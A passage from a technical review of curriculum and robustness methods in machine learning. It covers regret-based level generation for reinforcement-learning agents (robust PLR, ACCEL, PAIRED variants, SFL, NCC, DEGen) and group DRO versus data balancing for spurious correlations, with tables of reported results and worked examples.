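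Not learning from the fresh random levels discards half of the agent's experience, and Jiang and colleagues call the idea counterintuitive. They do it because random levels pull the policy toward the average-case objective. They analyze a game in which an adversary that raises regret supplies a share p of the training levels and a random generator supplies the rest. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the largest regret of the agent's policy at an equilibrium is at most 2(1 − p) above the lowest possible. At the p = 0.5 of their experiments, this allows an excess of 1, which is no constraint because regret cannot exceed 1. In one game they construct, the lowest possible largest regret is 0.5, but an agent that trains on random levels half of the time can settle on a policy with a largest regret of almost 0.75. When the agent learns only from high-regret levels, p is effectively 1 and the excess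 disappears.

In experiments, robust PLR also did better than the original PLR while learning from half as much data. The table gives average test returns in eight unfamiliar mazes (after training with 25 blocks) and on 20 simulated copies of Formula One tracks. The two columns use different scales.

| Method | Mazes | Racetracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| Worst-case adversary | 0.0 | not tested |
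| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | **0.6** | **534** |

Robust PLR also ran faster than PAIRED. Training for 250 million steps in the mazes took about 100 hours on one processor for the PLR methods, 160 for PAIRED and 40 for domain randomization. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the random generator with PAIRED's adversary while keeping the buffers. This prevented PAIRED's collapse on the racetracks, but its average of 293 was still below that of domain randomization.

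### Scoring a level with one agent

PLR has no antagonist, so robust PLR estimates regret from the agent's own records. Write V(s) for the return that the agent's network predicts from state s. After each step, the prediction error compares that prediction with the reward r that followed and the prediction for the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The *positive value loss* adds up the errors from each step to the end of the episode, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the steps:

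$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\;0\right)$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. The score is high when the agent did better than it predicted, which suggests that it has not yet learned to play as well as it could. Jiang and colleagues warn that the estimate is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

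*Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the predictions with the highest return R_max that the agent has ever had in that level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in three steps for a reward of 1, having predicted returns of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With γ and λ equal to 1, its return exceeds these predictions by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo are both the average, 0.67. On its next attempt, the mouse makes the same predictions but misses the cheese. Its return is now below every prediction, so positive value loss is zero. Maximum Monte Carlo stays at 0.67 because it still compares the predictions with the earlier return of 1. If the mouse has never reached the cheese and predicts that it won't, both scores are zero, even if its true regret is large.

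### Editing levels

PLR can find only levels that its generator produces. Suppose a useful maze has walls in ten particular cells. If 60 of the 169 cells hold walls at random, the chance that all ten are among them is about one in 50,000. PLR cannot start from a maze that already has nine of them.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), which adds an editing step to robust PLR. Each time the agent trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL then makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the edited level is added to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts from empty rooms.

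Editing levels in this way is an evolutionary search in which levels survive based on their estimated regret. It assumes, as Parker-Holder and colleagues state, that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. If a maze with ten particular walls has high regret, a maze with nine of them probably does too, and a single edit can add the last. If regret jumps only when all ten walls are in place, mazes with only some of them are no more likely to survive than others, and editing doesn't help.

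After 20,000 updates, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the hand-designed test mazes, measured by interquartile mean, while robust PLR's solved under 80%. In random mazes of 51×51 cells, which take over ten times as many steps as the training mazes, ACCEL solved 53% and robust PLR 25%, while the other methods failed. Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross ground with stumps, pits and stairs. ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times robust PLR's. Much of that gain came from starting with simple terrain, which mattered more than editing in this task. They note that a simple starting level may not exist in every domain.

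POET, an evolutionary method, has also been applied to the walking task. It evolves a population of robots together with their terrains and relies on hand-set rules for how hard a terrain may be. ACCEL produced terrain of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% as many simulated steps. However, ACCEL trains a single robot, which crossed only 12% of the hardest terrains, while POET trains a specialist for each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used both robust PLR and ACCEL to test regret-based training against proxy goals.

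### Repairing the learned adversary

An adversary that learns to design levels could in principle use what it learned from one maze when designing the next, whereas ACCEL builds each level separately. Mediratta and colleagues therefore went back to PAIRED and tested three changes.

To stop the adversary from settling on a few designs, they added an *entropy bonus* to its reward and the agents' rewards. This bonus rewards a policy for spreading its choices over many options. To help a protagonist that had fallen behind, they penalized differences between its action probabilities and the antagonist's. The antagonist serves as a demonstrator because it can already do well in the adversary's levels. In some runs the antagonist also imitated the protagonist. Finally, they replaced the learned adversary with ACCEL's random editing, but kept the gap between protagonist and antagonist as the score.

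On the racetracks, the entropy bonus and two-way imitation together clearly beat robust PLR. When trained on mazes with 25 blocks, PAIRED's agents succeeded in an average of 24% of attempts across 12 test mazes. Adding the entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and adding one-way imitation as well raised it to 59%, close to robust PLR's 64%. Imitation without the bonus lowered the success rate from 24% to 18%. When agents trained on mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked best without imitation.

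The entropy bonus was the only change that helped in both the mazes and the racing, so much of PAIRED's trouble seems to have come from an adversary that stopped exploring too soon. The best form of imitation changed from task to task, so a developer with a new simulator would have to test the options again. Replacing the adversary with random editing helped PAIRED on the walking task, but this version still did worse than ACCEL there, and in the mazes it did worse than PAIRED with the entropy bonus. Since the editing came from ACCEL, Mediratta and colleagues conclude that positive value loss picked better training mazes than the gap between two agents did.

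## Does a robust objective change what a large network learns?

Robust objectives change how much each training case counts, which matters when a model has to do worse on one case to do better on another. A large neural network often doesn't have to, because it has enough parameters to fit every training example almost perfectly. Its average loss, worst-group loss and regret under any reweighting of the training data are then all near zero. Such a network is close to optimal on the training data under all three objectives, even if it fails on new examples from a rare group.

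The problem is most severe in supervised learning, where the training set is fixed and a network can memorize it. An agent that trains on a steady supply of new mazes can't memorize them all, though one trained on a short list of mazes could.

### Group DRO on networks that fit everything

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 with group DRO, the algorithm that gradually shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss. They used three datasets in which some irrelevant feature usually goes with the right label:

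- Waterbirds is the set of bird photographs from the earlier section, with 56 waterbirds on land as its smallest group.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the model must tell blond hair from dark. Its smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs that have such a word but where the first sentence implies the second.

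Sagawa and colleagues took networks already trained on other data, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further with either ERM or group DRO. Under standard settings, training continued until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. In other runs, they prevented this either by penalizing large parameter values 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual, or by stopping early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentence pairs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

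| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
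| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues found that, under standard training, every network got at least 99% of its training examples right, even in the worst group. Group DRO then made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. They say it brought no improvement, although their results show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.

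Once the network could no longer fit every training example, the examples it got wrong depended on the objective. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The widest gaps in the table overstate group DRO's advantage, because regularization made ERM worse on the image datasets. With each objective at its best setting in the table, group DRO still leads by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

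Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalized worse. On Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for the largest group of 3,498, so training puts more weight on the smaller group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

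### Reweighting single examples

DRO can also reproduce the average-case solution for a reason unrelated to network size. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied divergence balls, which reweight single examples instead of groups. In classification, a prediction is either right or wrong, so the worst distribution in the ball can only move weight from the examples the model gets right to those it gets wrong. How much weight it can move depends only on the model's average error rate. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower average error therefore also has the lower error under its worst distribution, unless the ball is so large that both are wrong every time.

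The best policy in the three-policy table depends on what counts as a case. When each maze was one case with an expected return, a cap of k = 2 favored the all-rounder. Suppose instead that each attempt is a case, in which the agent either reaches the cheese or fails. In training, the corner-runner fails in 9.9% of attempts and the all-rounder in 10.9%. With a cap of 2, the worst distribution doubles these rates to 19.8% and 21.8%, so the corner-runner wins. It wins at every cap up to about 10, above which both policies fail in every attempt under the worst distribution.

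Developers can't run gradient descent on a count of errors, so they train with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which grows as a wrong prediction gets more confident. Hu and colleagues show that DRO gains little from this substitute. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, some solution of DRO makes the same predictions as the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution. With limited data and a model that has one output, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to examples with high loss. In regression, where models are usually trained and used under the same loss, a steeper loss may bring real robustness, but it also makes the model sensitive to outliers.

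Hu and colleagues respond by building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the uncertainty set, for example that it acts on groups of examples. Suppose one classifier makes errors on 5% of examples, all of them in a group that makes up 5% of the data, and another makes errors on 6%, spread evenly. Reweighting individual examples favors the first classifier, while group DRO favors the second, because its worst-group error is 6% compared with 100% for the first.

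### Why the weights wash out

Group DRO still has the interpolation problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general account of it, covering every algorithm that, at each step, gives each training example a weight and then lowers the weighted loss. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO are all of this type.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each gradient step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the weights affect only how much each input contributes. The total change is therefore a combination of the training inputs, however long training runs. If none of the inputs is a combination of the others, exactly one such change fits every example, and every weighting that drives the loss to zero must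 produce that change.

For example, take a linear model with three parameters that start at zero, and two training examples. The input (1, 1, 0) should give 1, and the input (0, 1, 1) should give −1. Many settings of the parameters fit both, including (0, 1, −2). But gradient descent can only reach points of the form a × (1, 1, 0) + b × (0, 1, 1), and the only one that fits has a = 1 and b = −1, which gives (1, 0, −1). If the second example counts a hundred times as much, training takes a different path but reaches the same model.

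Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small and each training example's weight converges to a positive value. They also trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, balanced weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

A very wide neural network behaves almost like a linear model during training, so the result carries over, and the difference between its predictions under any such weighting and under ERM shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. A penalty on the parameters changes this only if it keeps the network from fitting the training data closely. If the penalized network still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most a multiple of √ε, plus a term that vanishes with width. This matches the CelebA results, where group DRO had no effect under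 the usual penalty and a large one under a penalty strong enough to lower training accuracy.

For classification with the logistic loss, the theory is less complete. The loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. In a linear model, their direction settles on the boundary that leaves the widest margin around the training examples, however those examples are weighted. For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues prove a comparable result only when training includes a penalty.

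The theorems describe very wide networks trained for a very long time. Training in practice doesn't fully meet these conditions, which may explain the gain on Waterbirds under standard training, since a network can classify every training image correctly while its loss is still above zero. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly outperform ERM in real applications.

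Zhai and colleagues' analysis also suggests what might work better. The final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so a developer can collect or create more examples, or start from a better pretrained network. The developer can also change the loss. They cite work showing that the example weights do affect the final linear classifier if the loss falls off more slowly than the logistic loss as predictions become confident.

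### Balancing the groups instead

A developer with group labels can use them without DRO by giving every group equal weight and minimizing the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by sampling from each group equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO with the best settings they found. On MultiNLI, balanced sampling reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

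Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a wider search. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, trained each one five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out validation data. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the model must recognize toxic online comments. They also tested a cruder form of balancing called subsampling, which randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

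| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | **72.0** | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | **89.1** | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | **86.9** | 87.1 | **78.0** | 69.9 | **80.5** |

Group DRO's lead over balancing comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling and slightly below subsampling's 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing overcorrects on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model gains little by relying on them, and full balancing gives up a lot of data to fix a minor problem. Group DRO, by contrast, can adjust the weights only as much as the group losses require.

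ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA here, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the best ERM runs of Sagawa and colleagues, who used the same kind of network. The wider search over learning rates and batch sizes probably explains most of the difference, though neither paper tests this. Group DRO's lead over ERM fell from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 to 7 on CelebA.

Choosing the settings well mattered more than choosing the objective. When Idrissi and colleagues picked settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, group DRO's mean over the four datasets fell 14.9 points to 65.6%, and ERM's fell 15.6 points to 57.9%. ERM tuned with group labels in the validation set (73.5%) therefore beat group DRO tuned without them.

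With only weak regularization and no early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points and equal sampling lost 12, but subsampling lost only 1.5. This would be expected from the analysis by Zhai and colleagues, because subsampling changes which examples are in the training set, while the other two change only the examples' weights. Subsampling was also almost eight times faster per pass than group DRO.

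Idrissi and colleagues conclude that if a method can throw away more than 90% of the data and still match the others, either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the extra data.

### When the rare group is tiny

Each rare group in these datasets has at least 56 training examples. Developers of medical systems may have far fewer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (April 2026) built training sets of 800 images with 8 in each of the rarest groups, and validation sets of 200 with 2. One dataset contained tissue samples from two hospitals, and the color of the images was correlated with the presence of cancer. They also used a small set of ovarian follicle images without changing its proportions. On each dataset, they trained a small image network (ResNet-18) from scratch with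 ERM, then applied several methods to correct it.

Group DRO and a method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data generally did worse than methods that first identify which features the network relies on. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method. It alters a training image until the network changes its answer, and a human expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If darkening a watermark makes the network switch from "not smiling" to "smiling", the altered image joins the training set with its old label. In the experiments, a second model can replace the expert. The method creates new examples for the rare groups, which is one of the remedies Zhai and colleagues recommend, instead of giving more weight to the few that exist.

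This is weaker evidence against group DRO than it seems. Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned the wrong feature, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout training on the task. With two validation images in a group, that group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender report that this makes model selection unreliable. The winning method also comes from earlier work by Bender and colleagues, apparently the same Bender, so an independent test would be useful.

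All of these networks are very small by 2026 standards. Since the starting point matters so much in the theory, results for a randomly initialized ResNet-18, or for BERT, may not hold for a model pretrained on a large part of the internet.

### Is regularization part of the method?

Defenders of group DRO can reply that nobody proposed using it alone. Sagawa and colleagues emphasize regularization in their paper's subtitle, and their procedure also uses group labels and worst-group validation accuracy. On this view, group DRO's failure without these does not count against the full method.

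On Waterbirds, under the same strong penalty, ERM classified 21.3% of the worst group correctly and group DRO classified 84.6%, which is evidence against the claim that the objective never matters. The case for group DRO over balancing is weaker, because balancing uses the same labels, penalties and selection rule and comes within two points of group DRO on average.

It also makes the method more demanding. Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to get stable hyperparameter settings, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

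The group labels have to match the misleading feature, too. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to cows and camels. There are two groups of pictures, each half on grass and half on sand. In the first, every animal on sand is a camel, and the animals on grass are half cows and half camels. In the second, every animal on grass is a cow, and the animals on sand are half cows and half camels. No weighting of the two groups makes the background uninformative. With equal weights, 75% of the animals on sand are camels and 75% of those on grass are cows. Putting all the weight on the second group balances the sand pictures but leaves only cows on grass.

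Imprecise groups may harm performance less. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, but replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

### Separating the objective from balancing and selection

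An experiment could measure how much of group DRO's benefit comes from the objective itself. It would start from one large pretrained network and a dataset with known groups, and train it in four ways:

1. ERM.
2. Equal sampling from every group.
3. Group DRO.
4. Fixed weights, set to the average weights that group DRO used in its own run.

Each method would get the same number of settings to try, with regularization ranging from none to enough to clearly lower training accuracy. The researchers would then choose each method's best model twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. The second choice requires no extra training. They would compare the chosen models on a separate test set with many examples of every group.

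The difference between ERM and equal sampling measures the effect of balancing, and the difference between the two ways of choosing measures the effect of selection. If group DRO beats equal sampling but not the fixed weights, its only advantage is a better mix of groups, which a developer could also find by tuning. If it also beats the fixed weights, changing the weights during training is itself useful, as it can be in theory when the loss is not convex. If the results of Zhai and colleagues carry over to such networks, all four methods should give nearly the same results wherever the network fits the training data perfectly.

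Idrissi and colleagues have already run much of this on smaller networks, but they did not include the fixed weights and reported the effects of selection and regularization separately, averaged over the four datasets.

The comparison also needs to vary the number of validation examples. If a model's accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate of that accuracy from 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the gap between group DRO and subsampling on three of the four datasets in the table. Running the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 validation examples per group would show how many labeled examples a developer needs to detect a difference between group DRO and balancing.

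## Can training find the situations where regret is high?

The minimax-regret guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the level where the agent's regret is highest. Robust PLR and ACCEL approximate this adversary with a buffer of levels ranked by scores based on the agent's own predictions. If those scores don't track regret, the agent trains on the wrong levels and the guarantee no longer applies.

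### A test of the regret scores

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared the two standard scores with how often an agent succeeds in *No Regrets*. In their main task, a simulated wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to cross a walled map 11 meters on a side and reach a goal without hitting anything. They ran their best policy trained with PLR and maximum Monte Carlo on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the policy on these levels again and recorded the scores.

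If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a perfect policy always succeeds, an agent that succeeds with probability p has a regret of 1 − p. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as p rises. The maximum Monte Carlo estimate rose slightly with p instead. The positive value loss estimate was very noisy, and it ranked many levels the agent had already mastered as highly as levels the agent solved only some of the time.

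That result covers one policy in one task, but Rutherford and colleagues also recorded what the buffers contained during training, averaged over three runs. The last column of the table gives their proposed score, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
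| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Levels with the highest p(1 − p) | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The regret-based buffers mostly held levels the agent could already solve. Their higher mean success rate suggests that the scores screened out unsolvable levels, but the remaining levels were hardly more useful for practice than random ones.

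Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions are the cause, since a robot that sees only its surroundings can't accurately predict how well it will do. The scores are also inherently biased toward easy levels, because both depend on successful attempts, which are least likely in the hardest levels.

### Sampling for learnability

The proposed replacement, *learnability*, needs no predictions:

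$$\text{learnability}(\theta) = p_\theta\,(1-p_\theta)$$

Here p_θ is the agent's success rate in level θ. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half of the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. In a solvable pass-or-fail level, regret is 1 − p_θ, so learnability is regret multiplied by p_θ. The extra factor is there because an agent learns from attempts that earn a reward, and it earns no reward in a level where every attempt fails.

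A simple case leads to the same formula. Suppose one parameter x sets the success rate p in a level through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), so a small change in x raises the success rate most when p is one half. When p is near 0 or 1, the curve is almost flat and the same change has very little effect.

Rutherford and colleagues' method, *Sampling For Learnability* (SFL), works as follows with its default settings:

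1. Generate 5,000 random levels and have the current policy play each one for 2,000 steps, without learning from them.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and put the 1,000 highest-scoring levels in a buffer.
3. Update the policy 50 times, each time on 256 levels, half from the buffer and half newly generated.
4. Discard the buffer and return to step 1.

Step 1, finding the levels, takes little time in a fast simulator because it can run up to 25,000 levels in parallel and computes no gradients. In the grid mazes, it took 2.2 seconds per cycle, while training took 35 seconds. In a slow simulator, step 1 could take up most of the run time.

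### Testing each policy on its own worst levels

Earlier studies mostly tested agents on a few hand-designed mazes. Such mazes are arbitrary and can't show whether an agent is robust in its worst case. Rutherford and colleagues instead draw 10,000 random solvable levels, have a policy play each one ten times, and select the α% where it succeeded least often. The policy then plays those levels again, and its score comes only from this second round.

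The second round matters because a level can score badly in the first by chance. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of success on every level. If it attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times, it will succeed six or fewer times on about 128 of them, and its measured success rate on the worst 1% will be about 58%. On new attempts at those same levels, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

The result is the conditional value at risk of success over solvable levels. With α = 1, it corresponds to a cap of k = 100 in the earlier section on reweighting.

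On the robot task, all methods had about the same average success rate over the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones across a wide range of α. In the grid mazes, most methods were similar on the hand-designed tests, and SFL was clearly ahead on the worst levels. It also did best when four robots shared a map, where the regret-based methods couldn't beat domain randomization. Extra tuning doesn't seem to explain SFL's advantage, because it got 60 tuning runs on the robot task, while PLR got 90 and ACCEL got 270. When the mazes had half as many walls, the methods were about equal.

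To test whether regret itself or only its estimates were at fault, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with 1 − p as the score and let it sample only solvable levels, where 1 − p is close to true regret. This oracle was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. When it could sample any level, it favored unsolvable ones and did poorly. This isn't evidence against regret, because in an unsolvable level regret is 0 but 1 − p is 1. With those levels included, the score was equivalent to the worst-case objective and failed in the same way.

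Part of SFL's advantage comes from leaving out levels where p is 0 or 1. Giving all other levels the same score still beat every regret-based method on the robot task and on XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change between tasks, though by less than learnability did. On the robot task, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 worked best, and one that peaked at 0.99 worked badly. PLR and ACCEL also did better with learnability as their score than with maximum Monte Carlo, which suggests that the score was their main weakness.

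The worst-level test can also miss rare levels. A kind of level that occurs once in 100,000 random draws will usually be missing from a sample of 10,000. The test therefore measures the bad tail of the generator's distribution, which may be far from the largest regret.

### When luck decides the outcome

Learnability is also misleading when an agent can fail despite having nothing left to learn. In the nearly hopeless maze, even a perfect mouse has a success rate of 0.1, so the maze's learnability stays at 0.09 however long the mouse trains. A maze decided by a coin toss would always have the maximum learnability of 0.25, even though the agent's regret there is zero. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit SFL to deterministic tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes.

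*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) removes the second restriction. It replaces p(1 − p) with the standard deviation of the agent's returns in a level, multiplied by a bell curve that favors levels whose average return is typical of the buffer. The method still needs a deterministic task, because in a random one luck alone would make the returns vary.

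### An algorithm with a convergence proof

The main contribution of Monette and colleagues concerns the other gap in the theory. Dennis and colleagues proved what an equilibrium would guarantee, but not that training reaches one. PAIRED trains a neural network to build levels, and little theory covers games in which both players are neural networks. Monette and colleagues give the adversary a simpler job. It gets a fixed list of N levels and chooses only the probability y_i of each. The game is then

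$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{y}\;\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,G(\pi;\theta_i) + \alpha H(y)\Big], \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\log y_i$$

The entropy H(y) is larger when the adversary spreads its probability more evenly, and α sets how much the entropy counts. For any policy, the adversary now has a single best reply, which gives each level a probability proportional to exp(G/α). With α = 0.05, a level with a regret of 0.5 is about seven times as likely as one with a regret of 0.4. A very large α gives domain randomization over the list, and an α near zero puts nearly all the probability on the level with the highest regret.

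The adversary learns much faster than the policy, so it stays close to its best reply while the policy changes. Monette and colleagues prove that, for any chosen ε, the slope of the objective falls below ε at some step in training. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ when ε is small, so halving ε can take 16 times as long. The proof requires a smooth network and a minimum probability for every action and every level.

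Even so, the guarantee is weaker than minimax regret in several ways:

- A flat slope means only that small changes no longer help. A corner-runner may be at such a point if no small adjustment makes it noticeably more likely to reach the cheese.
- The entropy term can add up to α log N to the objective, so even the exact solution could have a largest regret that much above the lowest possible. With 4,000 levels and α = 0.05, about the scale of their maze runs, the excess can reach 0.41.
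- The proof says nothing about levels that aren't on the list.

The proof also doesn't cover learnability, because it requires the agent and the adversary to be opponents. They are opponents when the score is regret, since raising the agent's return lowers regret. But if the score is learnability, raising the agent's success rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increases both the agent's return and the adversary's score.

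Monette and colleagues found that the version covered by the theorem performed worse in practice, so their method, NCC, uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and usually lets new levels replace low-scoring ones. In the grid mazes, where they could calculate true regret, NCC with true regret clearly beat every other method on the worst-level test, including SFL and NCC with learnability. In XLand-Minigrid, where regret has to be estimated, NCC did much better than earlier methods only when it scored levels by learnability.

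### A better estimate of regret

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) kept regret as the target and tried to estimate it better. Their test case is a maze with a mouse, a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the mouse can ignore the key and door, and only a few require it to fetch the key first.

Their score, *maximized negative advantage* (MNA), looks for moments when things went worse than they could have. Starting from step t of an attempt, let A_j be the reward collected over the next j steps plus the agent's prediction for the state it has then reached, with later amounts discounted as usual. The estimate over n steps is

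$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0\le j\le n} A_j \;-\; A_n$$

In a deterministic maze, a better agent could repeat the first j moves and continue from there. So if the predictions are right, the best policy earns at least the largest A_j. The full score averages these estimates over n and t.

Suppose a mouse predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.7 when the cheese comes into view, but then takes a wrong turn and never reaches it. With no discounting, the estimate for the whole attempt is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Positive value loss is zero because the mouse did worse than it predicted. For the earlier mouse, whose predictions rose steadily until it reached the cheese, positive value loss was 0.67 and the whole-attempt estimate is zero.

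An unsolvable maze can get a high score if the predictions are too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

They also built a level generator, DEGen, that gets more frequent feedback than PAIRED's adversary, which receives one reward after it has finished a whole maze. DEGen fills in only the cells that come into the agent's view as it explores, and receives a score for each stretch of the attempt before it adds more cells. It can therefore learn more easily which of its choices made the agent struggle.

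The table gives success rates on eight hand-designed mazes of each kind, averaged over eight training runs.

| Method | Score | Ordinary mazes | Key-and-door mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | none | 76% | 52% |
| SFL | learnability | 88% | 68% |
| PLR | positive value loss | 75% | 3% |
| PLR | maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL | maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% |
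| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% |
| DEGen | MNA | **96%** | **93%** |

In the key-and-door mazes, PLR with either of the older scores did much worse than training on random levels. This is stronger evidence against those scores than the weak correlations on the robot task. A generator that built the whole maze in advance, also using MNA, reached only 34% in ordinary mazes, so DEGen's step-by-step reward seems to matter a lot. When the training mazes grew from 13×13 to 21×21 cells, DEGen still solved 80% of the key-and-door tests, while PLR with MNA fell to 43% and ACCEL with MNA to 31%. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, and every method in the comparison got the same number of updates, not the same computing time.

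The ranking changed in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo succeeded in about half of the test attempts, more than ACCEL with MNA, and DEGen was close behind. SFL succeeded in about 2%. All the methods used the settings from the maze experiments, so tuning might help SFL, but SFL searches for levels that the agent sometimes solves, and it can't help the agent much if it almost never finds any.

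### Curricula in 2026

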